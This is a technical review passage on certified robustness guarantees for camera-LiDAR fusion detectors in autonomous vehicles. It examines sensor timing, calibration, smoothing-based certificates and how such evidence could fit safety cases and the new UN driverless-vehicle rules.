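The certificate describes both inputs with a single number z, so it assumes that the camera and the LiDAR record the car in the same pose. A simulator can freeze the scene to ensure this. On the road, a car with a relative speed of 10 m/s moves 1 m during each turn of a LiDAR that turns ten times a second. If the software combines an image with the scan from one turn earlier, the camera may show the car at 12 m and the LiDAR at 13 m, and no single z describes both inputs.

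Much shorter delays are enough to invalidate the guarantee. In the table, a delay counts as extra movement of the 1,090 LiDAR points on the car's rear at 10 m, with σ_p = 0.5 and no other change. The last column gives the percentile that would have to reach the confidence threshold.

| Delay between the sensors | Movement at 10 m/s | D | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 1 cm | 0.66 | 25th |
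| 3 ms | 3 cm | 1.98 | 2nd |
| 5 ms | 5 cm | 3.30 | 0.05th |
| 30 ms | 30 cm | 19.8 | effectively zero |
| 100 ms | 1 m | 66 | effectively zero |

The limit for 1,000 runs is about 3.5 ms, and sensors in real installations are hard to align that closely. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) describes tests of a roadside installation whose sensors share a hardware trigger. The researchers tried different delays between the LiDAR and each of three cameras, and measured what share of an object's LiDAR points landed on that object in the image. The best overall delays for the three cameras were 30, 50 and 65 ms. For the camera with the 30 ms delay, 25 ms worked slightly better for distant people and cars. A fixed delay is thus a compromise, and this 5 ms difference alone exceeds the limit.

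The timing problem also affects vehicles. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset recorded on the road, compares three ways of aligning images with scans from a spinning LiDAR. Matching them by timestamp gave an average IoU of 0.374 between the two sensors' views of the same objects. Matching whole frames while allowing for the scanner's rotation raised this to 0.449. The best method calculates when the laser hit each object, chooses the image closest in time and corrects the object's points for its motion in between, which gave 0.462. Even with this method, the centres of the two views were 50 pixels apart on average, though timing may not account for all of that.

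*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes attacks that deliberately delay the data from one sensor. In the worst case, delaying the LiDAR by one frame reduced detection mAP by 88.5%. Delaying the camera by three frames reduced MOTA, a standard tracking score, by 73%. Part of the detection loss would also affect a detector without a camera, since a late LiDAR scan shows objects where they used to be.

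Engineers could include the delay in the certificate by treating the distance between the car's two apparent positions as a second parameter. If this distance can reach 65 cm in one direction, dividing it into 1 cm steps would multiply the number of cells by 65.

### Calibration errors

The simulator also supplies the exact position and orientation of each sensor. A fusion detector uses this calibration to project LiDAR points into the image, so the calibration is part of the detector, not its input. The theorem covers only changes to the input of a fixed detector, so adding noise to the input does not protect against calibration errors.

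With a focal length of 720 pixels, an error of 0.5° in the camera's orientation moves every projected point by about 6 pixels. If we instead described the error as a rotation of the whole point cloud, which is an input, D would be about 120 for a scan of 120,000 points at a typical distance of 20 m, far more than the proof allows.

Detectors tolerate such errors much better than the proof does. *MambaFusion* gives 0.5° as a realistic drift in vehicles on the road, caused by heat, vibration and stress on the mountings. With an error of that size, its detector kept 98.1% of its normal score, or 96.7% without a module that realigns the features of the two sensors. At 2°, the module added 6.5 points to the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size and other properties. It added 1.6 points even with perfect calibration, so it recovered about 5 points of the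 loss caused by the error.

Results were much worse on a dataset with imperfect calibration. Dur360BEV, a set of real recordings from a fisheye camera and a LiDAR, has no official calibration, so Liu, Wang and Shen estimated it from the data for *Geometry-Aware Fisheye-LiDAR Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection in Low-Overlap Setups*. BEVFusion scored 0.573 on a version of the NDS that leaves out speed, while a LiDAR-only detector scored 0.742. BEVFusion's average heading error was 59°, compared with 23° for LiDAR alone, so adding the camera made the output worse.

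Calibration seems to have been a large part of the problem, though the fisheye lens could also have contributed. On KITTI-360, which has properly calibrated fisheye cameras, BEVFusion matched the LiDAR-only detector CenterPoint at 0.469. *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* tested fusion systems with 14 types of corruption and similarly found that small errors in timing or calibration were enough to make them fail.

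A vehicle can check its calibration while driving. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) proposes a module that estimates a correction from the sensor data and applies it only if its confidence is high enough. The tests used artificial drift and left out timing errors, and an extension to tracking the vehicle's own motion did not succeed. A module like this could keep the calibration error small, but the certificate would still have to cover the remaining error. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of one sensor relative to the other, so checking ten values of each would multiply the number of cells by a million.

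### One car, one parameter, one frame

Huang and colleagues certify rotation and shift separately. One set of certificates covers a car that turns on the spot, and the other covers a car that faces forward at any distance from 10 m to 15 m. Neither set covers a car that is 14 m away and turned by 20°, although a vehicle that brakes while changing lanes can easily end up in that position.

With 1,000 runs in each of the 300,000 cells, certifying both at once would take 300 million runs per scene. At 20 milliseconds per run, a graphics card would need 69 days for one scene and almost 12 years for all 62.

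The bounds would also become weaker, because the lemma about cells adds the largest change from turning to the largest change from moving. If each alone gives D = 0.49 and both affect the two sensors in the same proportion, the total is 0.98. The 16th percentile at each grid point, rather than the 31st, would then have to reach the threshold. Halving the cells in both directions would restore the original bound but would require 1.2 billion runs.

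Everything in a scene except the target car stays fixed, including any pedestrians and buildings, because the theorem requires each value of z to always produce the same image and point cloud. Huang and colleagues describe the extension to several objects as straightforward, since software can match the boxes from different noisy copies. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because two cars that each turn by up to 30° to either side would need 600 × 600 = 360,000 cells.

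Each certified input is also a single snapshot. Huang and colleagues present the shift as a model of sudden braking, but the input contains only a car at some distance, not its preceding motion. Many current detectors combine the latest scan with several earlier ones, so if the target turned during that time, their input depends on its whole path rather than a single angle. Leaving out time can also make the certificate too pessimistic, because a tracker can bridge a gap of one or two frames in which the detector misses the car.

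### Tiny images and heavy noise

The images in the experiments measure 64 × 87 pixels. Huang and colleagues call this the standard setting but do not explain whether it is the whole camera image or a section of it. Each KITTI camera records about 250 times as many pixels. If the image spans 90° horizontally, the rear of the example car is about 8 pixels wide at 10 m and 5 pixels wide at 15 m.

Small images make certification easier. The distance between two images is the square root of a sum over all pixels, so with 250 times as many pixels, the same change in the picture produces a distance about 16 times as large. The image term in the earlier example would rise from 0.2 to 3.2, which alone exceeds the limit of 2.36. A detector can average out more noise in a larger image, so engineers could raise σ_x to compensate. Huang and colleagues tested only one image size, so it is unknown whether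 that would be enough.

They also give no unit for the noise on the point coordinates. Metres are by far the most likely, because all distances in the experiments are in metres. If the software had rescaled a 70 m range to 0–1, noise of 0.25 would scatter the points by more than 17 m and no detector could work. Even in metres, noise of 0.25 and 0.5 is about 12 and 25 times the 2 cm accuracy of the KITTI scanner.

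The random error of a real LiDAR therefore does not invalidate the certificate. If it behaves like the artificial noise, an error of 2 cm raises the total noise from 0.25 m to only 0.2508 m. Systematic differences between simulator and reality are more serious. A black car in the rain may return almost no points, and each missing return differs from the simulated one by several metres. The certificate for the simulated scan then does not apply to the real one.

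Heavy noise may also make the detector worse at its other tasks. A car 4.5 m long remains recognisable when its points scatter by half a metre, but a pedestrian is only about half a metre wide. Huang and colleagues include pedestrians in their scenes but report results only for cars, so the effect of smoothing on pedestrian detection is unknown.

Engineers could test the simulator by comparing it with real recordings. They could park a car on a test track, turn it to a series of measured angles, record it with both sensors and rebuild the scene in the simulator. Running the smoothed detector on the real and simulated data would show whether its confidence falls at the same angles in both. The paper's experiments include no such comparison.

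### Running the smoothed detector on the road

The guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, not the original, so the vehicle has to run the smoothed one. Huang and colleagues respond to concerns about computation by arguing that the heavy computation for certification happens beforehand, that smoothing is efficient afterwards, and that their method can adopt faster techniques as others develop them.

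At 20 milliseconds per run, however, one graphics card can process only five noisy copies between two LiDAR scans. In the earlier example, where 60% of all possible copies score above the threshold, the median of five copies falls below it 32% of the time. Using 100 copies reduces this to about 3% but would require 20 graphics cards.

The certificate makes this worse because it guarantees only that half of the copies reach the threshold at the least favourable pose. Engineers could add a margin by certifying the 40th percentile instead of the median, so that at least 60% of the copies reach the threshold. With D = 0.49, the 23rd percentile at each grid point, rather than the 31st, would then have to reach 0.8, so fewer scenes would pass.

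Lin and colleagues disagree that certification can be done beforehand. They argue that many safety-critical systems, including autonomous vehicles, must certify decisions at the point of use, and that tight bounds usually take 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input. At 20 milliseconds per run, certifying each frame would take between 3 and 33 minutes. Their method speeds up certification by up to 494 times on small computers such as the Raspberry Pi 4.

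That method would be difficult to transfer to a fusion detector. It uses a straight-line approximation of the network's response to noise to estimate the probability of each class, but a detector also outputs positions and angles. The approximation works best for small noise, and half a metre is not small. A more basic obstacle for physical transformations is that certifying the car ahead at other angles would require knowing what the sensors would record at those angles. Working that out would require a simulated copy of the street the vehicle is driving on.

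### A certificate is not yet security

Even if all these assumptions hold, the guarantee may not make the system secure. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this argument about certified robustness in *Position*, using mostly classifiers as examples. A classifier's certificate guarantees that the label stays the same within some distance of the input, but the label may already be wrong, or an attacker may already have altered the input. They note that a classifier that gave every input the same answer with the same probability would be certified everywhere but useless.

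Huang and colleagues avoid part of this problem because the simulator provides the car's true position. They certify that the detector reports a vehicle when there is one, and they compare its box with the true one. But a useless detector could still do well in their rotation test, such as one that always reports a car straight ahead with a confidence of 0.9, whatever the sensors record. If the target is the size of the example car and stands at the distance this detector reports, the box has an IoU of at least 0.55 at every angle up to 30°. Noise never changes the output, so the detector would receive both certificates. No real detector in the study received both in more than half of the scenes.

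The shift test would expose this detector, and so would ordinary test frames, on which the real detectors scored 100%. The example still shows why engineers should also certify that the detector reports nothing in scenes without a car, over the same range of changes to the surroundings.

Cullen and colleagues also object that attackers need not stay within the limits that a certificate assumes. They point out that the usual guarantees, which hold only for a limited total change in pixel values, are unlikely to cover geometric changes such as rotation. Huang and colleagues designed their method to cover such changes, so the objection is weaker here, although it still applies to changes of shape.

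Cullen and colleagues also warn that people may take the word "guarantee" at face value and neglect other protections. This risk seems real for a headline such as "100% certified detection", because the figure covers 62 simulated scenes, one car and one parameter at a time.

An attacker can use certificates to find where a detector may be weak, because they show where it is safe. With the separate bounds for 600 angles, an attacker could choose the angle at which the detector is most likely to miss a parked car. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend giving only trusted people access to certificates. But restricting access would make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes like those in Huang and colleagues' tables.

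## Other ways to obtain guarantees for geometric change

COMMIT relies on an unproven assumption about how the sensor data change between grid points. Other methods can prove a limit on that change or do without a grid, but they deal with simpler problems than a car turning in front of two sensors. Most apply to classifiers, which give a whole input one label and draw no bounding boxes.

Some of these guarantees, including the one from Huang and colleagues, are probabilistic. They rely on random runs of the network and have a small, known chance of being wrong. Deterministic guarantees do not have this chance of error, because the software calculates limits on the output of every layer. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this layer-by-layer analysis does not scale to large networks.

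### Adding noise to the angle

COMMIT adds noise to pixel values and point coordinates. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) instead adds noise to the parameter of the transformation where possible. To protect a classifier against changes in brightness, for example, TSS brightens or darkens many copies of the picture by random amounts and reports the most common label.

This works if applying the transformation twice is the same as applying it once with a different parameter:

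φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ),

where γ depends only on α and β. Li and colleagues call such a transformation resolvable. In the simplest case, γ is just α + β. If the noise is also normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the label cannot change as long as

|α| ≤ (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that receive the most common label, and p_B is an upper limit on the share that receive the second most common label.

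*TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) applies the same idea to point clouds. Rotating an object's points about the vertical axis by 10° and then by 20° is exactly the same as rotating them by 30°, so the formula holds. With σ = 20°, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the formula guarantees the label for every rotation up to 25.6° in either direction, using one set of random runs and no grid.

Success is usually measured by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee for the whole range. For objects of 40 kinds, each represented by 64 points, Chu and colleagues' method, TPC, achieved 81.3% for rotation through any angle about the vertical axis, with 99.9% confidence. DeepG3D, a deterministic method, came close to TPC for rotations of up to 60° to either side (81.0% against 83.8%) but could not handle a full circle. For rotations of only 3°, DeepG3D's certified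 accuracy fell from 79.1% with 64 points to 32.3% with 1,024, where TPC reached 90.5%. COMMIT's bound also weakens as the number of points on the target grows, because COMMIT adds noise to the coordinates. The formula for noise added to the angle does not include the number of points.

### Bounding the interpolation error

Rotating a picture is not resolvable. The rotated pixels rarely land exactly on the pixel grid, so the software has to interpolate between neighbours, and two rotations of 15° give a slightly different picture from one of 30°. For such cases, TSS adds noise to the pixels and checks a grid of angles, an approach that COMMIT later adopted. The label is safe at every angle if

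M < (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) at every grid angle,

where M is the largest difference between the picture at any angle and the picture at the nearest grid angle.

Unlike Huang and colleagues, Li and colleagues prove a limit on M. As the picture turns, the spot from which each pixel takes its colour moves along an arc, so the pixel's value can change only at a limited rate. This rate depends on the pixel's distance from the centre and the contrast between neighbouring pixels. Adding up these rates gives L, the fastest possible change in the squared difference g between two pictures. Between two angles a small step h apart, g cannot exceed the average of its values at those angles plus L · h / 2. The paper uses L · h, which is also safe. Calculating g at these extra angles requires comparing pictures but not running the network. For the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset, calculating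 the limit with 556 grid angles and 200 finer ones in each interval took less than two seconds per picture.

On CIFAR-10, TSS achieved a certified accuracy of 63.6% for rotations of up to 30° in either direction, compared with 10.6% for DeepG, a deterministic method. On ImageNet, which has larger images, TSS achieved 30.4% for the same rotations and 26.4% for changes in size of up to 30%. An ordinary network correctly labelled 74.4% of the unaltered ImageNet images.

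The smoothed network was less robust in practice than the ordinary one, although only the smoothed network's result was guaranteed. When the researchers searched for the most harmful change in size, the smoothed network labelled 36.4% of the ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 49.8% for the ordinary network. Smoothing had a similar effect on CLOCs for small rotations.

### Why a car turning in a scene does not fit

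The formula for resolvable transformations requires software that can transform an input it has already transformed. This is impossible when the transformation turns a car in an image, because the image doesn't show the surfaces that a further turn would reveal. On the road, a smoothed detector has no 3D scene from which to generate the randomly turned copies it needs.

TPC also assumes that turning an object moves its points but neither adds nor removes any, which is not true of a LiDAR scan of a turning car. Chu and colleagues leave out changes of position and size because the usual preparation moves each object to the centre and scales it to a standard size. That step requires the object to be already cut out of the scan, which is the detector's job. It also removes the car's distance, which a shift changes.

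Li and colleagues show that the grid method covers any transformation whose pixel values change continuously or with finite jumps, so in principle it covers a turning car. However, the method needs L, which is unavailable because no formula limits how fast the simulator's output changes. Huang and colleagues therefore had to assume that the inputs differ most at the ends of each cell. *GSmooth* (2022) similarly criticizes earlier smoothing methods for covering only simple transformations with convenient mathematical properties.

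### MMCert: voting on random subsets

MMCert already protected two kinds of input at once. Wang and colleagues tested it on a network that marks the road surface, using KITTI camera images together with depth images of the same size. They limit how many pixels an attacker may change in each image, but not how much each pixel may change.

The software picks 9,000 of the 465,750 camera pixels and 1,000 of the depth pixels at random, removes the rest and runs the network. It does this 100 times, and each location receives the label that most runs gave it. If an attacker changes r₁ camera pixels and r₂ depth pixels, the chance that a random subset contains none of them is

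Q = [C(n − r₁, 9,000) / C(n, 9,000)] · [C(n − r₂, 1,000) / C(n, 1,000)],  with n = 465,750.

Runs on untouched subsets give the same label as before. In the worst case, all the others, a share of 1 − Q, switch from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by 2 · (1 − Q). Apart from tiny rounding terms, the label is therefore safe if

p_A − p_B ≥ 2 · (1 − Q).

Even when all possible subsets agree, Q must be at least 0.5. With the settings above, this allows up to 31 changed pixels in each image, or 35 if only the camera image changes and 322 if only the depth image does. The real limit is lower, 17 changed pixels in each image by the same calculation, because 100 runs are not enough to prove that all subsets agree and the permitted error of 0.1% has to cover every location.

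A moving car exceeds this limit almost immediately. The rear of the example car measures 130 by 108 pixels at 10 m. If the car moves 1 cm farther away, its left and right edges shift by 0.065 pixels each, so the 216 pixels along them show slightly more background. Their stored values change wherever the car and the background differ by about 15 or more of the 256 brightness levels, and MMCert counts a pixel as changed however small the difference. The distances of the 1,090 LiDAR returns from the rear also change by 1 cm, and these returns alone exceed the limit of 322. COMMIT's full range of distances is 500 times as long as this 1 cm movement.

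MMCert is better suited to small, local attacks. At 10 m, 31 pixels correspond to a sticker about 8 cm square. Treating each input separately also helps. In a test on recognising emotions from video and sound, where an attacker could change eight frames of each, MMCert guaranteed the correct answer for more than 40% of the clips. An older method that draws one subset from both inputs together guaranteed none.

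### When the camera moves instead of the car

Several methods guarantee a network's output when the camera moves and the scene stays still. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) names two that use smoothing. Camera-motion smoothing adds random noise to the camera's pose, much as TPC adds it to the angle, and pixel-wise smoothing adds it to the pixels.

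Deterministic methods have so far dealt with much smaller movements. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes MetaRoom, a test in which programs try to prove that a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves. The images measure 32 by 56 pixels and the networks have four or six layers. The camera typically moves 0.01 mm or rotates 0.00025° to either side. With ranges this small, it would take 250,000 proofs to cover the 5 m in Huang and colleagues' shift experiments and 120,000 to cover their 60° range of rotations.

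*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) avoids a simulator by using a formula that links the camera's pose directly to the pixel values. It derives upper and lower limits for each pixel from this formula and applies them to a network that recognises runways. A homography converts one view of a flat surface into another, so it suits a runway. It would also suit the rear face of a car, but not the side that appears when the car turns.

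A guarantee for camera motion cannot replace one for changes in the target vehicle. If the camera turns by 10°, the car moves sideways in the image, but its rear still faces the camera. If the camera moves forward, the car grows in the image as it would if the car moved closer, but so does everything else. Such a guarantee would be more useful for the ego vehicle's movements, such as its nose dipping under braking.

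### Proving a lower limit on IoU

*VerifIoU* (2024) presents a deterministic method for a detector that draws a single box around a runway. The method calculates how far each edge of the box can move when the image changes slightly, then finds the lowest possible IoU. *VerifIoU* compares two ways of finding this minimum. One bounds each operation in the IoU formula separately, and the other bounds the IoU as a whole.

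Suppose, as an invented example, that the true box measures 100 by 100 pixels and each edge of the predicted box may be off by 5 pixels. The smallest possible intersection is 90 × 90 = 8,100. The largest possible union, calculated separately, is 110 × 110 + 10,000 − 8,100 = 14,000, so the guaranteed IoU is 0.58. The worst actual box measures 90 by 90 and has an IoU of 0.81. The guarantee is lower because it assumes a box that is both 90 and 110 pixels wide, which is impossible, and COMMIT's bound is loose for the same reason.

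*VerifIoU* leaves non-maximum suppression, the step that removes overlapping boxes, to future work. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes certified defences for object detection as still at an early stage, and lists this step among the difficulties, along with box prediction and the matching of boxes by IoU. Its detector limits how strongly most of its layers can react to a change in the image, so it needs no noisy copies. This would remove most of the computation that COMMIT needs at run time. However, the part that predicts the boxes has no such limit, and the paper reports better results under attack but no guarantee.

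### Limits on every image a renderer can produce

A more direct way to close the gap between grid points is to calculate limits on everything the renderer could produce there. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji et al., 2025) does this for Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as many soft, coloured blobs. It calculates limits on the pixel values that hold for every image from a continuous range of camera positions, and it can also handle changes in the scene itself. According to the paper, the method is 2 to 14 times as fast as the only earlier one, which works on scenes built from meshes.

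Such limits could replace COMMIT's assumption for the camera. If each pixel has a lowest and a highest value within a cell, no two images in the cell can differ by more than the square root of the sum of the squared ranges. The same approach would not fix the LiDAR certificate, because correct limits would have to include the jumps at the car's outline.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, extend guarantees for geometric change to a system that steers by camera. They calculate limits on the images for a range of positions, then use these limits to calculate the set of positions the system can reach next. Knowing this set would be more useful than knowing whether the detector finds the car in one frame, but they tested the method on standard control problems, not road traffic.

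Guarantees about an object's actual position exist mainly for known objects. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) proves limits on the error in the camera's estimated position relative to a known flat target, using a network whose parameters come from geometry instead of training. This method does not apply to vehicles on the road, which can be any model. For detectors that learn from data, *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) notes that researchers can so far verify only local robustness, meaning stability under small changes to a given input.

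### Later certificates for several sensors

The table compares the main methods. "Certain" means that the proof does not depend on random samples.

| Method | What changes | What it guarantees | Certain or probabilistic | Size of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSS, Li and colleagues | The whole picture's angle, size, brightness or blur | Label of the picture | 99.9% confidence | 224 × 224 pixels |
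| TPC, Chu and colleagues | Angle or shape of one isolated object | Label of the object | 99.9% confidence | Up to 1,024 points |
| MMCert, Wang and colleagues | A few pixels in each input | Label at each location | 99.9% confidence | Two images of 375 × 1,242 pixels |
| MetaRoom test, *VNN-COMP 2025* | Camera position or angle, by tiny amounts | Label of the picture | Certain | 32 × 56 pixels |
| *VerifIoU* | Small changes to the image | IoU of one box | Certain | One runway per image |
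| Abstract rendering, Li and colleagues | Camera position or scene | Limits on pixel values, not on a detector's output | Certain | Gaussian-splat scenes |
| COMMIT, Huang and colleagues | One car's angle or distance | Confidence score and IoU | 95% confidence | 64 × 87 pixels and a LiDAR scan |

The preprints of 2025 and 2026 seem to contain no later certificate for a camera and a LiDAR together. The closest is for text and images. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive one guarantee for changes to both and test it on filters for unsafe content. They describe existing smoothing guarantees as limited to one type of input, overlooking MMCert and COMMIT. Their contribution is to combine discrete changes, such as replacing a word, with gradual ones, such as altering a pixel's brightness.

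LiDAR data from a turning car have a similar mixture of gradual movement and jumps. A certificate could perhaps treat the jumps as a limited number of arbitrary changes, as MMCert does, and measure only the gradual movement by distance. It would have to tolerate at least the 20 or so returns that can jump together. Nobody seems to have tried this with a fusion detector.

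## What a safety case and a regulator would need from such a guarantee

A certificate covers one detector, one scene and one range of poses, but before a driverless service can start, somebody has to judge the whole vehicle in all the traffic it will meet. The usual tool for this is a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, based on evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market.

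A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. For instance, the claim that a taxi does not run into the vehicle ahead depends on detecting that vehicle in time, predicting its motion, deciding to brake and having brakes that work. A certificate could support part of the claim about detection. Every claim applies only to stated operating conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, so evidence from dry city streets at up to 50 km/h does not support a claim about a motorway in snow.

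### What standards and UN rules ask of perception

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken. A typical case is a detector that runs as designed but misses a turned car. The standard provides a general framework for arguing that the remaining risk is reasonable, and it includes monitoring after release. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so it fits a car that happens to stand at an awkward angle better than an object shaped to deceive the sensors. The 2022 edition is still current, but ISO has listed it for revision since October 2025.

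ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with the risk that an AI component's output is not good enough. It describes properties of AI systems that engineers can use to build a convincing safety claim. According to ISO, it does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, and it has been due for revision since February 2026.

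The American standard UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) focuses on the safety case. It lists topics the case must address, including perception and machine learning, but largely leaves the choice of methods to the manufacturer.

The UN rules have more legal weight. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules require an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They cover the whole driving task, including real-time perception (Shoosmiths, *UN automated driving regulation*). Manufacturers demonstrate safety through a safety case instead of fixed test procedures (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving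 Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely less on pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road.

The rules have two versions because two international agreements govern vehicle regulations. Regulation No. 185 is the version for the first agreement, under which countries recognise each other's approvals. It was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects it to enter into force in January 2027.

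The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for the agreement that includes the United States and China. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that the regulation does not apply automatically and that each country has to start its own process to adopt all or part of it. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with a planned chapter on safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs gives July 2027 as the end of the comment period.

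None of these documents appears to require a mathematical robustness certificate. Neither the published scopes of the two ISO documents nor the UN's explanations of its rules mention one. A manufacturer could still submit one as evidence. A proposed UN guidance text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, allows several ways of applying the human-driver standard and does not presume that any is better. A certificate alone would not be enough to compare a system with a human driver, because it contains no information about how a human would cope with the same scene.

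An approval authority would probably ask more questions about the simulator. Manufacturers have to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A proposed amendment from June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require them to document the limitations of each set of simulation tools. Huang and colleagues' paper would not satisfy such a request, because it does not compare simulated data with real recordings.

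### A worked argument for the vehicle ahead

Suppose a company wants to use certificates in a safety case for a driverless taxi on dry city streets, at up to 50 km/h. The company claims that the taxi detects the vehicle ahead early enough to stop. The table sets out one possible argument.

| Step | Evidence needed | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the range of headings and distances | Traffic recordings with labels that do not come from the taxi's own detector | Road logs contain many vehicles outside the range |
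| Choose the thresholds | Measured reaction time, braking performance and false alarms | The taxi stops later than planned or brakes for nothing |
| Certify recorded scenes | A random sample of scenes, a comparison of simulated and real data, and all results, including failures | The detector repeatedly misses a car parked at a certified pose on a test track |
| Check calibration and timing during every drive | Logs of the delay between the sensors and of how well their data line up | LiDAR points drift away from the matching objects in the image |
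| Cover the remaining cases | Track tests, road data, and tests of tracking and radar | Hard braking, short gaps, or vehicles that the detector finds only at close range |

Huang and colleagues based their 30° limit on typical lane changes, but a safety case would need measurements, for example the range of angles that contains 99.9% of vehicles ahead and a list of the exceptions, such as cars emerging from driveways. If the labels came from the taxi's own detector, any vehicle it missed would also be missing from the statistics, so engineers need a second source of labels, such as human labellers or roadside cameras.

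The range of distances follows from braking. A taxi that takes half a second to react and then slows down by 6 m/s every second needs

13.9 · 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 · 6) ≈ 23 m

to stop from 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). If the LiDAR sits 2 m behind the front bumper, the detector has to find a stationary vehicle by the time it is 25 m from the sensor. Huang and colleagues' shift experiments end at 15 m, which is enough only up to about 35 km/h.

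Certifying all distances from 5 m to 25 m would take 2,000 cells of 1 cm, or about 11 hours per scene on one graphics card. Adding every rotation of up to 30° to either side would raise the time to about 278 days. With today's methods, the company would have to certify distance and rotation separately and rely on ordinary tests for cars that are both turned and far away.

The confidence threshold should be the one at which the driving software reacts to a vehicle. If the threshold is too low, the taxi brakes for vehicles that do not exist.

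Braking depends on the position of the target's nearest surface, which IoU measures poorly. Suppose the taxi plans to stop 1 m behind the example car, but the detector places the car 1.5 m too far away. The box has an IoU of 0.5, and if the error persisted, the taxi would hit the car at about 9 km/h. Limiting the error to 0.5 m would require an IoU threshold of 0.8, but no detector in the study received a rotation certificate for an IoU much above 0.6.

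Engineers could instead use COMMIT's intervals for the box numbers to certify directly that the near end of the box is never more than 0.5 m too far away. In the earlier example of a box with an uncertain centre, COMMIT could guarantee an IoU of only 0.65, although the near end was never off by more than 0.2 m. That box would fail an IoU threshold of 0.8 but meet the 0.5 m requirement for braking.

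To certify a recorded scene, engineers must first rebuild it in a simulator. Comparing the rebuilt scene with the recording at the original pose gives at least one check on the simulator. Engineers should also publish or submit the result for every scene, because summary figures alone are hard to check, as the contradictions in Huang and colleagues' tables show.

A certificate that assumes perfectly aligned sensors applies on the road only while the alignment is good enough. If the taxi approaches a stationary car at 50 km/h, a delay of about 2.5 ms between the sensors uses up the certificate's entire tolerance at a distance of 10 m, so the taxi has to measure the delay continuously and slow down or stop when the delay exceeds the limit. Current certificates do not include an allowance for calibration errors, and the company would also need one.

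Many cases remain, including towed cars, bent trailers, crash damage and heavy rain. Tracking can help with brief misses. If the detector normally finds the target at 30 m instead of 25 m, the taxi can still stop after the detector misses the target in three successive scans. Radar can provide another measurement, although it also needs testing on unusual vehicles.

Monitoring on the road can reveal failures that the tests missed. GlobalAutoRegs summarises European Commission research that looked for warning signs in data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. These measures give a warning only after the taxi has come close to another vehicle. Software could give an earlier warning by searching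 the logs for vehicles that the detector first reported at, say, 12 m, although they were in plain view at 25 m.

### What 62 successful scenes would prove

Even perfect results leave uncertainty about scenes that nobody has certified. If a share f of all scenes would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen scenes all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

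f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 62, the limit is 4.7%. Even if the 62 scenes had been a random sample of real traffic, about one similar scene in 21 could still fail. Huang and colleagues' scenes all come from one simulated town, so their results do not establish this limit for real roads.

The calculation treats every certificate as correct, but each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If these errors are independent, the limit on the share of scenes in which the detector really falls short rises from 4.7% to 5.0%. A scene counts as a failure even if the detector falls short at only one angle, so the limit does not measure the share of vehicles that the taxi would miss.

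The next table shows how many scenes would have to pass to establish a lower limit. The computing times are for rotation certificates with 600 cells, at 20 milliseconds per run.

| Share of scenes that could still fail | Scenes that must all pass | Time on one graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 62 | 9 days |
| 1% | 299 | 6 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 11 years |

A company can divide the computation among many graphics cards, but rebuilding thousands of real streets accurately would probably be harder. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare vehicles. If a towed pickup appears in one in 100,000 scenes, a random sample of 29,956 scenes has only about a 26% chance of including one.

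### Certificates and scenario tests

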